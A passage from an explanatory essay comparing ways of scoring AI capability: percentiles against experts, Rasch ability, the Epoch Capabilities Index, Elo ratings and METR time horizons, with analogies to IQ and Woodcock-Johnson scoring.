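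Companies can affect the group too. Lewis imagines a company that could release a much stronger model all at once or through a hundred small upgrades. The upgrades would push each rival down a hundred places in the rankings, though the final model would be the same.

Child psychologists have had a milder version of this problem. Nancy Bayley (1949) followed a group of children to age 18 using several tests, including the 1916 and 1937 Stanford-Binet. The tests' publishers had chosen their norm groups in different ways, so the norms were "not equivalent in difficulty", and a child's IQ could change because she had switched tests. Bayley compared the children with one another as well as with the published norms. AI evaluators could similarly use a fixed set of old models as a reference group. The group's average would not change, but new systems would soon score far above every model in it.

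### Systems better than every expert

A percentile can't measure how far a score is above the best person in the reference group. At the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest in September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all twelve problems within the same five-hour limit as the teams. The best of the 139 university teams solved eleven. The system did better than every team, but the result doesn't show by how many standard deviations.

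The formula for z still produces a number. If the system in the earlier example succeeds in 99 per cent of its runs instead of 80, it is 5.0 log-odds ahead of the average expert and has a z of 4.2. If expert scores follow a bell curve, about one expert in 65,000 is that good. Many fields don't have 65,000 experts, and no evaluator could test that many.

That rarity depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Experts' abilities might instead follow a logistic distribution, which resembles a bell curve with slightly thicker tails. With the same standard deviation, the original system, with its 80 per cent success rate, would be at about the 94th percentile rather than the 93rd. One expert in 1,900 would match the improved system, instead of one in 65,000. Data from a few dozen experts can't show which curve is right that far into the tail.

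Small numbers of runs make this worse. If a system succeeds in all six of its runs, evaluators who take the result literally would give it infinite log-odds and therefore an infinite z. Evaluators need hundreds of runs to distinguish a success rate of 99 per cent from one of 99.9 per cent, yet going from the first to the second would raise z from 4.2 to 6.1.

Mental ages can't measure ability above the level where average adult performance stops rising. Deviation scores work beyond that level, until someone outperforms everyone in the norm group. Most gifted adults still fall within a large norm group, but for AI this limit already matters in the areas where systems are strongest.

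### Rasch ability and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Several other scores keep rising as systems improve and don't need a human reference group. The simplest is Rasch ability, which on METR's tasks matches the logarithm of the time horizon almost perfectly. Each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of success on every task by the same factor, so the score has a definite meaning even for systems no person can match, as long as the suite still contains tasks those systems sometimes fail.

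However, few people have an intuition for multiplied odds, and the units are equal only in log-odds. Lewis accepts that evaluators might find tasks that fit the Rasch model and give a true interval scale. But he thinks the scale would still measure success at benchmark questions, which might relate very unevenly to the ability people care about.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers far more kinds of test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted its original version to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Most models had taken only a few of the benchmarks, so the method has to link models that never sat the same test. If one model took benchmarks A and B, and another took B and C, their scores on B connect all three. The equation is

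expected score = σ(α(C − D))

This is an IRT model with whole benchmarks in place of single items. C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is a slope that differs between benchmarks, and σ is the logistic curve, which turns log-odds into a score between 0 and 100 per cent.

A unit of ECI doesn't have the fixed meaning of a Rasch unit, because slopes differ between benchmarks. An extra unit of C multiplies the odds by 2.7 on a benchmark with a slope of 1, and by 7.4 on one with a slope of 2. The zero and the size of the unit are also arbitrary, since adding a constant to every C and D, or doubling them all and halving the slopes, leaves every predicted score unchanged. Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, an old language benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65.

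Epoch AI scaled the published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. One point is therefore a twentieth of the gap between those two models. Epoch AI says that a score is meaningless on its own, but that a 10-point rise should be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. It adds that other things people care about need not rise linearly with the index.

One way to give the index a meaning is to convert it back into hours. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of METR's horizon on about 60 per cent of the models that had both, then tested it on the rest. The fit was good (R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the individual benchmarks with enough data):

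horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

For GPT-5, this conversion gives a horizon of about three hours, compared with the 2 hours 17 minutes that METR measured on its original suite. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the horizon, so a rise of 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every 4.3 months. Converting scores to horizons gives them a familiar unit, but it also brings back the problems of using human time.

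Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software and cybersecurity, which work much like age equivalents but use the typical model in place of the typical child. A model with a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well at mathematics as the typical model with a general ECI of 160.

One of Lewis's objections to the ECI is that its equal intervals come from the logistic curve rather than from the data. The model assumes that, on every benchmark, a rise from 50 to 73 per cent is the same gain in capability as a rise from 88 to 95 per cent. Without this assumption, the data would only support a ranking of the models. The ranks alone come close to reproducing the ECI scores anyway, with a correlation of about 0.97.

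A more serious objection is that developers write tests that current models find hard but not impossible, so the tests change along with the models. Suppose progress is slowing, but each new benchmark separates models over a narrower range of ability than the last. Scores would keep climbing quickly, and analysts could detect the slowdown only by assuming that all benchmarks have curves of the same shape. The same problem arises in school testing with vertical scaling, which joins tests for different ages into one scale. Depending on the method, the same pupils' progress can seem to speed up or slow down as they get older.

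The mix of subjects can also skew the index. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't capture everything a model can do. They found that Claude models did better than their capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models showed the reverse. If developers add many hard coding benchmarks, models that specialise in coding will rise on a scale meant to measure general capability.

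The index has no maximum, but it becomes less precise when models score near the top of its benchmarks. *A benchmark is a sensor* gives the example of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A score of 50 per cent implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while 95 per cent implies 176, give or take 4. The margin is wider at 95 per cent because a large gain in capability there adds only a few points to the score. Time horizons also become less precise as models approach the limit of METR's longest tasks, though Epoch AI can add a harder benchmark without timing people on it.

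Adding a benchmark can slightly change the ECI of a model that nobody has retested, because Epoch AI fits all the scores together. In November 2026, Emilia Álvarez and Barry changed the calculation to give better-founded uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models (*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). This helps readers judge whether a two-point lead is real, but not whether two points at the top of the scale represent as much ability as two points lower down.

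Nguyen and Fithian explain that the ECI can combine many benchmarks because it isn't tied to an outside quantity such as human time, but this also makes it harder to interpret. METR now uses both kinds of measure. Kinniment and colleagues report its own capability index, MCI, as well as time horizons. The meaning of one point on any such index depends on the statistical model and the chosen tasks, unless evaluators tie it to something outside them, so Lewis's objection about intervals also applies to MCI.

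### Elo-type ratings

Elo ratings, which come from chess, replace the test with an opponent. The chance that player A beats player B is

chance that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, and a 100-point lead means a 64 per cent chance of winning. For AI systems, a "game" can be a vote in which a person sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one.

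The formula is the Rasch model in different units, with an opponent in place of the test item and one Rasch unit equal to about 174 Elo points. Ratings can also support ratios. If a player's strength is defined as 10 raised to the power of the rating divided by 400, doubling that strength doubles the odds of beating any opponent. Zero strength means always losing, so this scale has a clearer case for a true zero than any other score discussed here.

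In chess this is close to what people mean by ability, since the aim is to win, but most work has no opponent. Lewis points out that a model that beats another at coding with odds of 1,000 to 1 isn't a thousand times better. It may just produce slightly better programs every time. A rating also doesn't show what a system can do, so a user who learns that a model has gained 100 points can't tell whether it can now build an online shop.

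Elo ratings have a similar ceiling. The best chess engines almost always draw when they start from the normal position, so organisers make them start from positions where one side already has an advantage. The engines' ratings then partly depend on which positions the organisers choose. Ratings based on votes also hit a ceiling when voters can't tell which answer is better.

With a shared slope of 0.6, one doubling of the time horizon looks like this on the different scales:

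| Scale | Size of one doubling |
|---|---|
| Rasch ability | 0.6 units |
| Elo, with tasks as opponents | 104 points |
| ECI | about 5 points |
| Deviation score, with an expert spread of 1.2 | 7.5 points |

The Rasch, Elo and deviation figures are exact conversions of the same log-odds. The ECI figure comes from an observed relationship, which may change as Epoch AI adds benchmarks.

### Several scores from one test

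Educational psychologists usually don't have to choose between these scores. The Woodcock-Johnson, a widely used set of tests of ability and achievement, reports a growth score, age equivalents and standing among peers. Riverside Insights' *WJ IV™- Age and Grade Equivalents vs. Standard Scores and Percentile Ranks* explains how the publisher calculates them.

The age equivalent, standard score and percentile are all calculated from the W score, a Rasch-type scale on which 500 is roughly the average performance of a ten-year-old. A child who scores ten points higher than another has three times the odds of getting any given item right. The age equivalent is the age at which the child's W score is the median. For the standard score and percentile, the publisher subtracts the average W score of the child's age group from the child's W score and converts the difference using the distribution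 of scores in that group.

Suppose a ten-year-old has a W score of 490 on two tests, and her age group averages 500 on both. If the typical score rises with age in the same way on both tests, her age equivalents are the same. But suppose the standard deviation is 10 points on the first test and 20 on the second. Her standard scores are then 85 and 92.5, at the 16th and 31st percentiles, so the same delay is more unusual on the first test.

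Suppose she is tested again two years later and scores 502 on the first test, while her age group averages 512 with the same spread. Her W score has risen by 12 points, but her standard score is still 85. A teacher might think she has learned nothing if he sees only the standard score, or miss that she is as far behind as before if he sees only the W score.

The Woodcock-Johnson also has a relative proficiency index, which estimates how well a child would do on items that her typical peer gets right 90 per cent of the time. A child ten W points behind that peer would get 75 per cent of them right. The index is often more useful to a teacher than a percentile, because a child can have a low rank and still manage most of the work.

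A similar report for an AI system could start from Rasch ability on a fixed set of tasks. Suppose the average expert, working under an eight-hour limit, does as well as an AI system with a two-hour horizon, and the experts' spread is 1.2. A report on two imaginary systems, using a slope of 0.6 and setting ability to zero at a one-hour horizon, would contain:

| Score | Older system | Newer system |
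|---|---|---|
| Rasch ability | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 50% horizon | 4 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% horizon | 48 minutes | 3 hours 14 minutes |
| Percentile among experts, eight-hour limit | 69th | 93rd |
| Success on tasks where the average expert succeeds 90% of the time | 94% | 98% |

A forecaster would use the first row, someone planning projects would use the horizons, and an employer comparing the system with job applicants would use the percentile. The last row would interest anyone who checks the system's work, since the failure rate falls from about 6 per cent to 2 per cent.

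All five rows come from the same runs, so if the tasks are unrepresentative, every row is wrong. The report would also need separate columns for different kinds of work, because a system can be at the 93rd percentile in programming but below the average person at visual puzzles.

The percentile would cost the most to measure. Thirty experts attempting 20 tasks under an eight-hour limit would need up to 4,800 hours, which would cost about 1.5 million dollars at the rate assumed earlier for METR's long tasks. Even then, the 95% interval for a measured spread of 1.2 would run from about 1.0 to 1.6, which would put the newer system anywhere from the 87th to the 97th percentile. If a system beat all thirty experts, the evaluators could report only that it did better than everyone they tested.
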